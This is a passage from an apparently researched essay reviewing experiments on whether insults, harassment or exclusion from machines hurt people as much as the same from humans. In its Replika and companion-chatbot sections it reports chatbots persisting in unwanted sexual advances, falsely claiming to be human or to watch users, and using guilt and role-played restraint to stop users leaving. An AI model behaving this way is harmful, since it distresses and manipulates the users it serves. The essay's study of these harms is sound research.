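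It is also unclear which technologies count as new. Heyselaar treats robots as novel in a 2016 study that found social responses and as familiar in a 2021 study that did not, though few people can have become used to robots in between. The evidence on whether experience weakens social responses is mixed too. Fogg and Nass wrote that people respond to a computer's flattery much as they do to a human's. Lombard and Xu report that when Johnson and colleagues tested flattery again in 2004, people with more experience of computers responded more positively to it, although they should have responded less positively if familiarity weakens the effect.

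A simpler possibility is that the true effect was far below 1.6 standard deviations even in the 1990s. Studies with 10 people per group often exaggerate effects, because only a big difference reaches statistical significance. Reeves and Nass found the effect in several versions of the experiment, so it probably wasn't pure chance.

### Does it apply to chatbots?

Heyselaar warns that people may soon stop seeing chatbots and robots as social actors. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* takes the opposite position for now, arguing that chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer.

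The argument about cues is the better of the two, because it still applies once people are used to chatbots. The tutor in the politeness experiment was deliberately given almost no human features. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and gave everybody the same facts in the same order. A chatbot calls itself "I" and responds to what the user said, which also makes its insults more personal. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the classic experiments were mostly single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots can adapt to a user over time. Failing to reproduce politeness toward the older machines is therefore fairly weak evidence about chatbots.

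Recent experiments with chatbots suggest that social responses have weakened but not disappeared. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated, with some changes, a 2019 study of whether a conversational, human style makes a chatbot feel more like somebody is there. It still did, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original study. This is consistent with social responses fading, although replications tend to find smaller effects for many reasons. *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* (2025) varied the source and politeness of feedback to learners, and concluded that people respond to politeness from chatbots much as they do to politeness from humans. For rudeness, the results of the Leiden experiment by Ludlage are compatible with anything from no reduction in its effect when the speaker is a machine to a large reduction.

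Familiarity might also change social responses without weakening them. Fortunati (2021) describes a proposal by Gambino, Fox and Ratan that people develop separate scripts for dealing with media. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, people now use these systems so often, and for so long, that the scripts they learn from machines could gradually replace the ones they learned from people. Someone who has had hundreds of pleasant exchanges with a chatbot may expect it to be helpful and could find sudden abuse more shocking than a newcomer would, so the proposal doesn't require D to rise with experience.

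If people stop being polite to chatbots, that does not mean chatbots can no longer hurt them. Politeness protects the other party's feelings, and users may drop it once they have learned that the machine has none. They might still care what it calls them, and repeated insults might not lose their force. On the discount view, users should stop being polite and stop being hurt together, because a machine without feelings cannot despise anybody. If the words themselves cause the hurt, insults could still hurt users years after they stop being polite.

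## The view that attachment and perceived mind decide the matter

The third view is that how much a machine's aggression hurts depends on how attached the person is to the machine and how much of a mind they perceive in it. Some versions add how lifelike the machine's behaviour is. The discount view and the media equation both treat machines as a single kind of speaker, but it would be surprising if an insult displayed by a parking meter hurt as much as one from a chatbot that someone has confided in every night for a year.

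This is probably the most plausible of the three views, though partly because it is so hard to refute. If D can take any value, the view is consistent with a large discount or none. It is useful only if it can be used to predict which machines will hurt which people.

### The threshold model

The most precise version comes from research on virtual reality, where either a person or a program may control the characters that people meet. *A theoretical model of social influence* (Blascovich, 2002) proposes that a character influences people only once the encounter feels like a meaningful exchange with somebody. Believing that a person controls the character makes this more likely, as does realistic behaviour, and one can make up for the other. A crude cartoon is enough if people think a human controls it, but a character they know is a program has to behave almost perfectly to have the same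 effect.

Realism here means how convincing the communication is. Blascovich and Beall (2010), in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, rank movement, such as nods and eye gaze, as the most important part of realism and photographic likeness as the least. A text chatbot has no body, so its nearest equivalent to movement is probably how well its replies fit what the user just said.

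The model makes an exception for automatic reactions. If a virtual character suddenly throws a punch, people flinch about as much when they know a program threw it as when they think a person did. Blascovich and Beall therefore agree with the media equation about these immediate reactions, and expect the label to matter only for conscious ones.

They also say that the more a situation matters to people's goals, the more realistic a known program has to be to influence them consciously. Their examples are falling in love, which matters a great deal, and chatting about the weather, which doesn't. A user who is in love with a chatbot has far more at stake than one who asks it about the weather, so the model implies that the chatbot must be more convincing to affect the user in love. Attachment alone should therefore make its hostility easier to dismiss, which is the opposite of what the third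 view claims. If people only become attached to chatbots that are already very convincing, as may well be true, then attachment is a sign that the chatbot has crossed the threshold, and it need not add anything to the harm.

If the model is right, lifelike behaviour should matter a lot when people think they are dealing with a program and much less when they think they are dealing with a person. Von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) tested this in *It doesn't matter what you are!* by having participants talk about themselves to a virtual listener. They told some participants that a person controlled the listener and others that it was a program, and the listener either responded to what it heard or did nothing. Responsive behaviour affected how participants rated the listener and how they behaved, while what they had been told barely affected either. So lifelike behaviour does matter,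 but contrary to the model, telling participants that a person controlled the listener did not make up for its unresponsiveness.

Von der Pütten and colleagues report that earlier tests of the model gave mixed results. In one, people did worse at an unpractised task when they believed their audience was human than when they believed it was a program, as the model predicts. But believing the audience was human didn't make them do better at a well-practised task, although a human audience normally does. Another study found the predicted pattern in how close people stood to a character, but only among women.

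The evidence on lifelike behaviour is stronger. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) collects research on what makes people feel that they are with a real person. Of its 17 findings on realistic behaviour, 12 were plainly positive and three showed no effect. All three findings it lists under photographic realism showed no effect, which fits Blascovich and Beall's ranking. However, people can feel that somebody is there without being hurt by them, and the outcomes that Oh and colleagues connect with this feeling are mostly pleasant, such as trust, enjoyment and attraction.

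### Two kinds of mind

Seeing "more mind" in a machine can mean seeing more experience or more agency in it. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear or embarrassment, and agency is the capacity to think, plan and control oneself. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner identified these two dimensions by having about 2,000 people compare the mental capacities of characters including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. People saw some agency in the robot but hardly any experience.

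Contempt is a feeling, so a machine needs experience to have it, but it may need only agency to judge someone. Someone who thinks a chatbot is clever but unfeeling could therefore laugh at "you disgust me" and still be stung by "your work is below average". If so, D should be higher for abuse than for criticism. But people may not separate contempt from judgment so neatly. Raveendhran and Foulk attributed people's low expectation of being judged by AI to how little they think it can feel, which suggests many people think judging requires feelings too.

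A correlation between perceived mind and hurt would not show which causes the other. Someone upset by a chatbot may conclude that it meant to upset them, just as people accuse a computer of spite when it crashes. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a machine that seems more or less humanlike before it does anything hostile. Some studies of exclusion by machines provide weaker evidence because they instead measure anthropomorphism and test whether it explains the hurt.

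### From broadcasters to companion chatbots

Attachment differs from perceived mind, because people can be attached to things they don't think have minds. *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), by Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, is the usual starting point for research on one-sided attachment. It describes how radio and television performers talk to their audience as if to a friend, and how viewers come to feel that they know the performers. One of its examples is "The Lonesome Gal", a radio programme whose host spoke to each listener like a lover.

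Horton and Wohl called these relationships parasocial because the performer doesn't respond to the individual viewer. The viewer owes the performer nothing, can leave at any time, and can count on the performer to behave much the same way every week. The relationship is fairly safe because a television host who doesn't know you exist can't reject you personally.

A companion chatbot, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant, removes much of this safety. It replies to the user and may remember what they have confided, so it can insult them personally and about things that matter to them. It is also less predictable than a television host, and some companions beg users not to leave. The relationship is still one-sided in that, as far as anyone knows, the chatbot feels none of the affection it expresses. Parasocial attachment can therefore explain why somebody would care about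 a chatbot, but the original theory barely covers being attacked by one.

A user who is attached to a chatbot can be hurt by it without believing that it has a mind. If they talk to it to calm down after a bad day and it starts to belittle them, they lose a source of comfort. Reminding them that it is a machine won't bring the comfort back, because they already knew that when they found it comforting.

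However, attachment could increase the harm without reducing the discount. Suppose an insult from a human stranger adds 4 points of distress and the same insult from an unfamiliar chatbot adds 2, so that D is 0.5. Among attached people, the insult adds 8 points from a human partner and 4 from a companion chatbot. Attachment has doubled the harm, but D is still 0.5. To show that attachment reduces the discount, researchers would have to compare hostile companion chatbots with hostile humans to whom people are equally attached. The field studies of companion chatbots don't make this comparison.

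### Sexual harassment by Replika

The best evidence that machines upset people outside the laboratory comes from users of Replika, a companion app. The company Luka launched it in 2017, and it had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. Users can choose whether their Replika is a friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner. They knew it was a machine because they had chosen a product sold as an AI.

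Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, started with 154,315 Google Play Store reviews. They removed very short and very long ones and used software to select those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and human readers rejected 240. The remaining 800 make up about 2% of the negative reviews, and some describe more than one kind of behaviour.

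| What the reviewer complained about | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued despite objections | 177 | 22% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13% |
| Flirting used to sell a subscription | 93 | 12% |
| Safety measures that didn't work | 85 | 11% |
| Sexual behaviour unusually early on | 79 | 10% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 3% |
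| Harassment, without enough detail to classify it | 317 | 40% |

Many users had tried to make the chatbot stop. One review reads, "It attempted to have sex with me after I said no several times" (the researchers reworded all the reviews slightly for privacy). Others said they kept voting down the offending messages, which was supposed to train the chatbot, but it carried on. One user had chosen the "brother" setting specifically to avoid being flirted with, and it flirted anyway. Some people who had paid for a romantic partner also complained that it went much further than they wanted.

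The most common reactions were discomfort, disgust and anger, but a few were much more serious. One reviewer reported "numerous panic attacks" and sleepless nights after the chatbot threatened to chase them. Another, who had downloaded the app to talk about their anxiety, said it had "traumatized" them and that they were crying as they wrote.

Namvarpour and colleagues say that these reactions mirror those of people harassed online by other humans. They accept that a chatbot, unlike a human harasser, doesn't intend to intimidate anyone, but conclude that the emotional toll is "not diminished by the non-human nature of the perpetrator". This would mean that D is zero, which their data cannot show. They had no reviews from people who had received the same messages from a human, and finding disgust and fear in both cases doesn't show that the reactions are equally strong. The reviews do show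 that knowing you have installed a chatbot doesn't always prevent serious distress, so D is below 1 for at least some people.

Even this needs a qualification, because some reviewers had stopped believing the label. Replika sometimes sent messages claiming that it was human or was watching through the user's camera. One reviewer concluded that the app was "real individuals typing", and another that a worker in India had watched them in private. Fear of a real stranger with access to your camera is not a reaction to a machine's hostility, and counting it as one could make machine hostility look more harmful than it is to people who believe the label. Laboratory studies have roughly the reverse problem, since participants suspect that the "human" is a computer.

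The reviews are also no basis for estimating how common such distress is. People choose whether to write one, and someone who shrugged off a crude message had little reason to. Harassment complaints never made up more than about 3% of a month's reviews. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* reports that "22% of users" experienced a persistent disregard for their boundaries, but that figure is a share of the 800 complaints, not of Replika's users. On the other hand, some people who were badly upset will have deleted the app without writing anything, and excluding the longest reviews may have removed some of the most serious complaints.

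Many of the complaints also express dissatisfaction with the product. The 93 reviewers who objected to flirting as a sales technique were often angry with the company. Several said they were sent blurred pictures with an offer to reveal them if they subscribed, and called it a scam. They could have felt cheated without feeling harassed.

In Drexel University's article, Namvarpour argues that users treat chatbots "as if they are sentient beings", which makes them more susceptible to harm. The reviews provide limited evidence for this, because the study didn't measure how much mind users saw in Replika or how attached they were to it. A few reviews do fit the idea. A longtime user who had relied on Replika when there was nobody else to listen wrote that it was painful to see what it had become, while a newcomer whose chatbot offered lingerie pictures in its seventh message, because it "missed"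 them, ended the complaint with "lol". But many other newcomers were upset. The 79 complaints about early sexual behaviour, in one case within five minutes, suggest that an unwanted advance can be shocking before users have had time to become attached. Reviewers' expectations might explain this better, since Replika's makers advertised it as "a companion who cares" and sexual messages are worse from something downloaded for support.

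### Pressure on people who try to leave

Some companion chatbots use the language of attachment to manipulate their users. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companions respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user on six popular apps, chatting for four exchanges and then announcing that it was leaving, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were attempts to manipulate the user into staying, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The manipulative replies included guilt, hints of something the user would miss, and role-played physical restraint. The apps produced these replies to what seemed to be new users, so the manipulation did not depend on the user already being attached.

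De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. For each manipulative reply, the researchers also classified participants' responses in 50 conversations where the participant had written back. A response could count as both polite and negative, or as neither.

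| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Polite | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | | |
| It had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 22% | 4% |
| Surprise that they were leaving already | 0.98 | 55% | 6% |
| A complaint that they hadn't given an answer | 1.46 | 39% | 11% |
| A plea that it existed only for them | 0.93 | 54% | 21% |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing their arm | 1.59 | 44% | 33% |

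All five manipulative replies kept people writing for longer, but few people seem to have been persuaded. Three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. Anger helped to explain the extra messages for all five replies, as people stayed to object. Curiosity also explained them when Jessie hinted at having more to say, but enjoyment did not explain them.

More than half of those who replied to the plea did so politely, and one person reassured Jessie that it had "been more than enough". Heyselaar did not find politeness towards desktop computers, but these replies suggest that people still extend it to chatbots. However, the percentages exclude everyone who left without replying, who were perhaps the least polite. Some of those who did reply were plainly unmoved, including one who wrote "lol" while telling Jessie that it was about to stop existing.

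If perceived mind matters, the plea should work mainly through guilt, because feeling guilty about leaving makes sense only if the chatbot can suffer. Guilt explained none of the additional messages. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, since guilt usually requires closeness and the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. A second experiment with 1,160 people compared chats of 5 and 15 minutes, and the length made no difference. This is weak evidence about attachment, because neither chat was long enough to create much of it and the only manipulative reply tested was the hint, which relies on curiosity. Someone who has spent a year with a companion might react differently to the plea.

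These experiments had no human sender either, but some participants made the comparison themselves. One wrote on Reddit that Jessie's reply was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left. The label can do little about this kind of hurt, because the hurt comes from the memory of a human. It also depends on the listener's history, not on any bond with the chatbot.

### Harms that need a relationship

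Attachment may also make new kinds of harm possible. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit. They classified most of them with the help of a language model, and judged that 29% contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Verbal abuse, such as telling a user "You're a failure", made up 6% of the harmful cases, and sexual misconduct 16%. Another 26% were what they call relational transgressions, in which the chatbot broke the rules of a relationship by being dismissive, controlling, manipulative or unfaithful.

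Many of these would not be offences if they came from an unfamiliar machine. One user was furious when they told Replika that their daughter was being bullied and it replied with a remark about Monday. The same reply from a customer-service bot would be a glitch. Another user felt deeply hurt because, in the user's words, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it". Nobody could feel betrayed in this way by a chatbot they had just met, however lifelike it was. For this kind of hostility, the third view is right almost by definition, because betrayal requires some form of relationship.

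It is harder to say whether attachment makes ordinary insults worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it "may amplify" the harm, but they studied the chatbot's behaviour and left its consequences to future research. Their excerpts are even less representative than the Play Store reviews, because people post screenshots that are funny or shocking. In one popular challenge, users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. The study's category of harm is also broad, and includes factual errors such as calling the French Open a golf tournament.

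Donated chat histories avoid some of these problems because they also contain uneventful conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations from 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after excluding those that were only role-played stories. Their taxonomy has 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as confiding in the AI or seeking comfort from it, and 35 relational harms. Signs of overreliance appeared in 63% of the conversations, but relational harm appeared in only 12 of the 114 (10.5%).

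Treating the AI as a genuine companion coincided with harm 27 times, more than any other behaviour did. But it was also very common, with 457 instances, so this is weaker evidence for the third view than the count alone suggests. Letting the AI decide emotional questions, such as whether the user was overreacting, coincided with harm in 20 of 87 instances, almost four times the rate for companionship. That would make sense if a machine's words hurt most when people trust its judgement, which is closer to agency than to experience. But all of the harm came from 12 people, so one or two unusual users could have produced the pattern.

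The overlap between overreliance and harm is also partly a matter of definition. Nguyen and colleagues count dependency and attachment as harms, which helps explain why emotional dependence on the AI often coincided with harm. In 16 of the 25 cases where it did, the harm was dependency or attachment. Hostility usually wasn't the cause in the other nine. Some users became sad while discussing their own problems, and others were upset that the AI wasn't caring enough. A man who had just told Replika that his wife was cheating on him was heartbroken when it responded by asking for his name.

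One of the 12 users did have a companion that was sometimes harsh. When she described her troubles with her boyfriend, the companion, which called itself Gackt, repeatedly blamed her emotional patterns. She protested that she felt blamed for what had happened and told it that she didn't need rescuing. She also kept confiding in it and asking for its advice, and once suggested that they date instead. She knew it was a machine, and had told it that she was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had nobody else.

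## Whether being ignored by a machine hurts as much as being ignored by a person

Researchers cannot find a person who behaves exactly like a companion chatbot, so it is hard to say how much the same treatment from a person would have hurt the chatbot's users. Being ignored is easier to study because a person and a program can ignore someone in exactly the same way. Psychologists were comparing the two by 2004, and exclusion is still the form of social aggression with the best tests of whether being told the source is a person or a machine changes how much it hurts.

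### A game of catch

Most of this research uses Cyberball, which dates from 2000. The participant sees two or more other players on a screen and clicks on one of them to throw the ball. The others are supposedly people at other computers, but a program controls them all. In the inclusion version, everyone receives the ball equally often. In the exclusion version, the participant typically gets it twice at the start and then watches the others throw it to each other, without any unkind words or a reason. A typical game has three players and 30 throws, and takes less than five minutes.

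The psychologist Kipling Williams, who designed the game, explains its effects with the need-threat model, which has three stages. Exclusion first causes immediate pain and threatens four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence. Williams thinks this reaction is a reflex that evolved because failing to notice real exclusion was so dangerous for our ancestors. It makes people react to the slightest sign of exclusion before they consider the circumstances. In the second stage, people think about what happened and start to recover, and it begins to matter who excluded them and why. The third stage, resignation, follows months or years of exclusion and brings helplessness and depression, so researchers can't ethically produce it in a laboratory.

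In Medical Xpress' *Ostracism hurts -- but how?* (2011), Williams says of the first stage of ostracism that "it doesn't matter who you're being rejected by". If that includes machines, knowing that a machine is ignoring them should not lessen people's hurt at first, though it might later. The media equation makes a similar prediction, but only for machines that give some humanlike cues. On Williams's account, people react to being left out, so even a machine with nothing human about it should cause the initial hurt.

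Researchers usually measure need threat by giving participants a questionnaire straight after the game about how they felt while playing. It includes statements such as "I feel poorly accepted" and "I feel non-existent". To measure the later reaction, researchers ask participants how they feel now, perhaps a few minutes after the game.

This small snub has a large effect. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants. On each study's first measure, excluded people did worse than included people by 1.36 standard deviations, which means the average excluded participant felt worse than about 91% of the included ones. In 19 studies that used the typical game and measured needs immediately, the difference was 2.05 standard deviations. On the last measure, taken on average about five minutes after the game,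 it was about three quarters of a standard deviation. The large effect makes D easier to estimate, but the participants were mostly young adults, so these figures are weak evidence about children.

### Telling players that it is only a computer

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, looked for a form of exclusion too trivial to hurt. In their first experiment, they convinced some participants that they were playing against a computer and others that they were playing against people. Exclusion by the computer and exclusion by people had comparable effects on all four needs.

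In the second experiment, the researchers again described the other players as either human or computer-controlled, but told some participants that a script dictated the players' throws. Being excluded under a script therefore didn't reflect a human player's dislike or even a computer's choice. Exclusion still hurt about as much. Zadro and colleagues took this as evidence of a "very primitive and automatic" sensitivity to exclusion.

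The scripted condition is stronger evidence against the discount view than the comparison between humans and computers. If scripted humans hurt participants as much as humans who chose to exclude them, contempt caused little of the hurt, and knowing that the excluder is a machine would remove little of it. Exclusion by a computer can then hurt about as much, even if people don't imagine that the computer despises them.

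These experiments were small, however, with 62 and 77 participants. Hartgerink and colleagues' figures for the first experiment put the interaction on the first measure at 0.11 standard deviations, compared with an exclusion effect of 1.63, which would be a discount or increase of about 7%. But if the 62 participants were divided equally among the four groups, the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 50% discount. The interaction on the last measure was much larger, at 1.12, so it would be rash to conclude from this experiment that circumstances don't affect later reactions.

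Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), in *Mobile Health Interventions*, describe Zadro and colleagues' results alongside other social responses to computers, such as politeness and enjoyment of flattery, and say that such responses are consistent but weaker than responses to people. This may be true of politeness, but the direct comparison gives no sign that people react less strongly to being excluded by a machine.

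### The largest comparison

Jauch and colleagues (2022) provide much stronger evidence in *Social pain by non-social agents*. They ran four studies with 1,048 participants and excluded people in three different ways, so the results are less likely to depend on some quirk of Cyberball. Their Bayesian analyses consistently supported the hypothesis that immediate need satisfaction is the same whether a human or a computer does the excluding. This is positive evidence that D is about zero, whereas Zadro and colleagues only failed to find a difference.

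These studies can't show that D is exactly zero. Even if all 1,048 people had taken part in a single two-by-two experiment, the margin of error on the interaction would have been about 0.24 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of a typical exclusion effect, so a discount of a tenth would be very hard to tell from none. But the studies do make a large discount unlikely for a few minutes of exclusion by strangers.

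The label made no difference to later reactions either. This is awkward for theories that rely on an automatic first reaction, because according to both Williams and the media equation, people can correct that reaction once they have had time to think. "It was only a computer" is about the simplest correction they could make, and it doesn't seem to have helped. Perhaps people don't bother to reason away a minor slight in a short experiment. Or perhaps they did think about it and still felt that the computer had treated them badly.

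The results on punishment support the second possibility, because people punished computers that had excluded them much as they punished humans. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, participants were much less willing to punish a computer than a human. Punishing a computer for not throwing a ball is just as pointless, but people did it anyway, which suggests that the similarity is not limited to their questionnaire answers.

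The obvious alternative explanation is that participants doubted the "human" players were real, which would pull D towards zero. *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism* gives some reason to reject this. In that experiment, the physical presence of the other players made the game more credible, but excluded participants reported no more need threat than usual. If doubt were hiding a large difference between being ignored by a person and by a machine, reducing that doubt should have made exclusion hurt more.

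### Robots and virtual players

A computer player in Cyberball is just a name and a small figure on a screen. In *Excluded by robots*, Hadas Erel and colleagues tested whether physical machines that don't look human could produce the same feelings, though they had no human comparison. One robot resembled a desk lamp, and the other was a ball that rolled on a dome. A magnet under the table moved a real ball between the players, while the robots turned to follow it, receive it and "throw" it. Twelve participants received 4 of the 39 throws, twelve received a third, and twelve received about three quarters.

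Of the 12 people in the first group, 11 said they felt excluded. The group reported a weaker sense of control, belonging and meaningful existence than those who got an equal share, though not significantly lower self-esteem. The researchers also used a reaction-time test, which doesn't rely on people describing their feelings. People normally take longer to recognise words about exclusion, such as "invisible", than neutral words. The excluded participants showed no such delay, which the researchers interpret as a sign that exclusion was already on their minds.

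Several participants were surprised by their own reactions. One said she had started telling herself that they were robots and everything was rational, "but I noticed that I was feeling things". The reminder did little to stop her feelings, just as repeating that it is only a movie does little for the filmgoer Reeves and Nass describe.

*Social stress in an interaction with artificial agents in virtual reality* (Rubo and Munsch, 2024) reports more modest results from 80 people, mostly students. Each person played two rounds of Cyberball with two virtual characters, who included them in one round and shut them out for the last 30 throws of the other. Unlike most researchers who use the game, Rubo and Munsch didn't pretend that people controlled the characters. Exclusion moderately increased stress and bad mood but had no detectable effect on heart rate, pupils or gaze.

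Cyberball has had inconsistent physical effects in other studies too, most of which told participants that the players were human, so these results are weak evidence that people's bodies respond differently to machines even when they report being upset. Heart rate rose in some studies and not in others, and levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose, fell or stayed the same. Rubo and Munsch suspect that the game is a poor model of exclusion in real life. If they are right, the close match between humans and computers may only show that both versions of the game are similarly mild, not that a chatbot could hurt someone as much as a group of friends who stop inviting them.

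### A factory and a robot called iCub

Two recent studies did find a difference, but in opposite directions. *Who Ignores You Matters* (Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier, 2026) tested 117 participants in a factory setting, with a coworker who either included or ignored them and was a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot. Being ignored threatened participants' sense of belonging, self-esteem and meaningful existence, most strongly when the coworker was human and least when it was an industrial robot. It also made them less motivated to win the coworker over by being more pleasant. Participants rated humans who ignored them as less likeable and less intelligent than robots that did.

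When participants explained in their own words what had happened, they tended to take exclusion by humans personally, for instance as a sign of dislike, and to attribute exclusion by robots to a mechanical or programming problem. The discount view predicts this difference, because a fault in a machine is not a judgment of the person it affects.

Part of the difference may come from inclusion, though. The more human the coworker seemed, the more satisfying it was to be included and the more painful it was to be ignored. If being included by a friendly colleague is nicer than being included by a robotic arm, D would be positive even if being ignored by either felt equally bad, as with the chatbot whose kindness gives no comfort. The study was also small for its design. If each participant met only one kind of coworker, there were about 20 people for each combination of coworker and behaviour.

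The fault explanation doesn't always protect people, either. In an experiment by Smith and Williams that PsyPost describes, participants were hurt when they stopped receiving replies to text messages, even though a technical problem could have been the cause. In Zadro and colleagues' second experiment, being ignored still hurt when the researchers had told participants about the script. So an innocent explanation may protect people only if it is the first one that comes to mind. People expect industrial robots to break down, but they may not think of the players in a ball game as equipment.

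A robot can also make people feel ignored when it overlooks them by accident. In Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues' *Beyond Attention* (2025), a humanoid robot called Ameca held practice job interviews in German with 35 international students, who stood in groups of five. The robot chose whom to question partly according to where its gaze fell, so students at one end of the row got less attention. Feelings of exclusion rose sharply once a student's share of the robot's questions and responses fell below about 11%, roughly half of an equal share. Students who felt more ignored also reported lower belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence. Yet 22 of the 35 thought that where they stood had influenced the robot most, so they could apparently see that its behaviour had little to do with them, and some still felt left out. The study had no human interviewer for comparison, so the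 students might have felt much worse if a person had overlooked them.

The findings of the factory study and of Jauch and colleagues' experiments could both be right. Exclusion by a coworker has consequences that exclusion by a stranger doesn't, since you have to work with that person tomorrow and other colleagues may follow their example. Knowing that the coworker is a machine can therefore remove more of the exclusion's meaning. However, people in Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments feared a stranger's judgement nearly as much as a coworker's, so the difference between coworkers and strangers may not fully explain why the findings disagree.

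The other contrary result comes from *How Dare You, iCub?* by Cocchella, Mongile and colleagues (2026). Sixty-two participants played a game inspired by Cyberball with iCub, a humanoid robot, and a person secretly working for the researchers. Cocchella and colleagues report that participants felt more need threat when the robot excluded them completely than when the person did, and that they judged the robot more negatively. Taken at face value, this would make D negative.

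But the design doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's exclusion. Both partners excluded the participant, and then one of them partly let the participant back in, so changing which partner excluded the participant completely also changed which one let them back in. Participants might have felt better when the robot let them back in because getting the ball back from a robot is more pleasant, not because the human's exclusion was easier to bear. Estimating D would also require groups whom both partners included throughout.

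The harsher judgement of iCub is easier to interpret. Erel and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, suggesting that people expect technology to respond to them and serve them. A robot that doesn't throw you the ball is being rude, as a person would be, but it is also failing at its only task. People could be indignant at this without feeling that the robot had lowered their worth.

### Why it might hurt

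Williams's alarm is the simplest explanation of why being ignored by a computer should hurt as much as being ignored by a person. It also fits other findings that knowing more about the excluders doesn't help. *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?* repeated an earlier experiment in which participants were excluded by members of a group they despised. The combined results showed no significant reduction in the effect of exclusion. If despising the other players doesn't make exclusion hurt less, it isn't surprising that knowing they are computers doesn't either.

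People seem to react to exclusion even when they are only watching it. Marinucci, Pagliaro and colleagues (2025), in *How low can you still go?*, had observers watch humans exclude a robot. The observers thought the robot felt bad, felt worse themselves and thought less of the humans. A second study found observers responded the same way to an excluded human. This suggests that the pattern of exclusion is enough to set off a reaction, although these experiments varied the victim, not the excluder.

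However, circumstances must affect the alarm more than Williams proposed. Hartgerink and colleagues examined 52 experiments that varied something besides exclusion. If Williams's model is right, these other factors should have made less difference to the first measure than to the last. Instead, the average interaction was larger on the first (0.46 standard deviations) than on the last (0.19), though the two estimates overlap and publication bias may have inflated the first. For measures of the four needs alone, the order was as predicted (0.39 and 0.77), but it reversed again when the researchers kept only studies that had clearly asked about feelings during the game and then afterwards. They call the support for this part of the model "tenuous". So circumstances can soften the immediate reaction, and we can't conclude from the theory alone that a machine label won't.

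Exclusion does seem to hurt less when people accept it as fair. In *Expecting Exclusion*, Jauch and colleagues discuss an experiment in which exclusion from a competitive game hurt about as much as exclusion from a cooperative one, except among people who endorsed the competitive norm, who were hurt substantially less. In their own four studies, merely expecting exclusion made no meaningful difference overall. The hurt may therefore be a response to a broken rule, that everybody gets a turn, and people may apply this rule to computers as well. On this account, labeling the speaker as a machine would help only people who think a program has no obligation to include them.

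The second explanation is anthropomorphism. In their 2022 studies, Jauch and colleagues gave it a role in making exclusion by a computer resemble exclusion by a person. It would also explain the punishment, since people may treat the computer as if it had meant to exclude them. Most of the excluded participants in Erel and colleagues' study attributed the robots' behaviour to not wanting to play with them. One compared it to playing with a person "who decides to toss only to another player".

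This explanation works less well for machines that have very little to anthropomorphise. Erel's lamp had no face or voice, and the computer in Zadro's second experiment supposedly had no control over its throws. In Marinucci and colleagues' third study, giving the excluded robot humanlike features made no difference to observers. People do see intentions in almost anything that moves, so the explanation could still hold, but then human features are not what matters, and making machines look less human won't protect anybody. It's also possible that people feel hurt by the exclusion first and then look for somebody to blame.

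The third possibility is that exclusion by a machine is simply frustrating. Researchers invite someone to play a game, but the person spends several minutes just watching. Anybody would score lower on "I feel that I am able to do what I want" after that, just as they would after a vending machine kept their money. People sometimes kick vending machines too, so frustration could explain the punishment without any hidden belief that the computer has a mind.

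Erel and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. Control was the need that differed most clearly between their groups, and exclusion had no significant effect on self-esteem, which should have fallen if the robots had made people feel unworthy. But belonging fell as well, and one participant wondered whether "maybe something is wrong with me", which isn't how people usually react to an ordinary machine. The factory study found nearly the opposite pattern. Being ignored threatened self-esteem, but the researchers don't list control among the needs it significantly threatened.

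The best evidence that being excluded is more than frustrating is that people dislike it even when they have no reason to want the ball. *Facing ostracism* notes that Cyberball still makes people feel excluded when they lose money each time they receive the ball. Somebody who only wanted to get something out of the game should be glad to be left out. But this finding comes from the ordinary version, with supposedly human players, and the same might not be true of exclusion by a computer. People ignored by humans might feel rejected while people ignored by a computer feel thwarted, and a D of zero would not reveal this difference because both groups could have the same questionnaire scores.

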